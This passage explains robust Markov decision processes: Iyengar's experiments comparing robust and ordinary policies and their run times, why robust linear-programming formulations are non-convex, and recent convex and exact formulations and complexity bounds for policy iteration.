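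At 95 per cent confidence, the robust policies earned about 15 per cent less than the optimal policy if the estimated model was correct. In the worst case over the uncertainty sets, they earned more than 2.5 times as much as the non-robust policies. Iyengar suggests that the robust and non-robust policies differ in only a few critical states, so the robust one can improve the worst case while losing little when the estimated model is correct.

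The second comparison favours the robust policy by design, because that policy maximises the quantity being compared. Iyengar generated the true transition probabilities himself, so he could have tested both policies on them, but he reports results only for the estimated model and the worst case. The experiments therefore don't show which policy would have done better under the true probabilities.

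A second group of experiments measured computing time on random discounted problems with 10 actions per state, λ = 0.9 and chi-square sets. Robustness barely changed the number of iterations, which was just over 150 for value iteration and three or four for policy iteration. With 200 states the robust versions ran faster than the ordinary ones, but from 400 states upwards each robust iteration took longer. With 500 states and ω = 0.95, robust value iteration took 8.8 seconds and the ordinary version 4.7. With 2,000 states the times were 650 and 136 seconds, a ratio of nearly five. Policy iteration at that size took 323 seconds with robustness and 55 without.

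Sorting should add at most a factor of about log|S|, and the measured ratios stay below that. But between 400 and 2,000 states the ratio for value iteration more than tripled, while log|S| grew by about a quarter. Iyengar notes that the bound might not hold for larger problems. He calls all these results preliminary and says the code needs optimizing before anyone can fully trust the times.

### Linear programming and exact solutions

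A third way to solve an ordinary MDP is linear programming, since the value function is the smallest V that satisfies V(s) ≥ E_p[r + λV] for every state and action. The natural robust analogue replaces the right-hand side with its minimum over P(s,a), but Iyengar points out that the resulting problem is not convex.

For example, let state A have a single action that leads to B or C, with no reward and completely unknown probabilities. The constraint is V(A) ≥ λ min(V(B), V(C)). With V(A) = 0, it holds when B and C are worth 0 and 10, or 10 and 0. Halfway between these solutions, both are worth 5 and the constraint fails, so the feasible set is not convex. One could instead look for the largest V that does not exceed the robust Bellman operator applied to V. This works for evaluating a single policy, but with several actions the inequality has to hold for only one of them, which again breaks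 convexity. The optimistic version avoids the problem because it maximizes over both actions and transition probabilities, whereas the robust version minimizes over the probabilities.

Grand-Clément and Petrik (2022) gave the first convex formulation in *On the convex formulations of robust Markov decision processes*. They replace the maximum over actions with a smooth approximation that has a parameter b, then use exp(bV) as the variable instead of V. The error in the value is at most log|A|/(b(1 − λ)), where |A| is the number of actions. The coefficients become enormous because a reward r enters as exp(br). With ten actions and λ = 0.9, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 requires b = 2,303, and a reward of 10 then enters as a factor of about 10 to the power 10,000.

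In October 2026, Zhong and Ye found an exact linear program for sets defined by finitely many linear inequalities, such as the L1 set but not the relative-entropy or chi-square sets. The program contains a copy of every evaluation and improvement step that policy iteration could need, with weights that force the solver to solve the steps in order. Its size grows only polynomially for a fixed discount factor λ, but a problem with 500 states and 10 actions would still need about 145,000 copies at λ = 0.9.

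Several papers from 2026 also bound the time policy iteration takes to find the exact answer. In January, Asadi and colleagues proved that it is strongly polynomial for L∞ sets if the discount factor is fixed, meaning that the number of arithmetic operations depends polynomially on the numbers of states and actions, and not on how many digits the probabilities have. In April, Suilen and Pérez (2026) showed in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* that it runs in polynomial time for all sets given by linear inequalities, again for a fixed discount factor. Zhong and Ye then obtained strongly polynomial bounds for L1 sets and several others.

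They argue that every few updates permanently rule out at least one suboptimal action in some state. At λ = 0.9, ruling out an action takes at most 29 updates, so the bound for a problem with 500 states and 10 actions is 130,500 updates. Iyengar's runs on problems of that size took about three updates.

The restriction to a fixed discount factor may be hard to remove. Suilen and Pérez show that a polynomial-time algorithm that works for every discount factor would also solve parity games, a class of infinite two-player games on graphs for which nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm.
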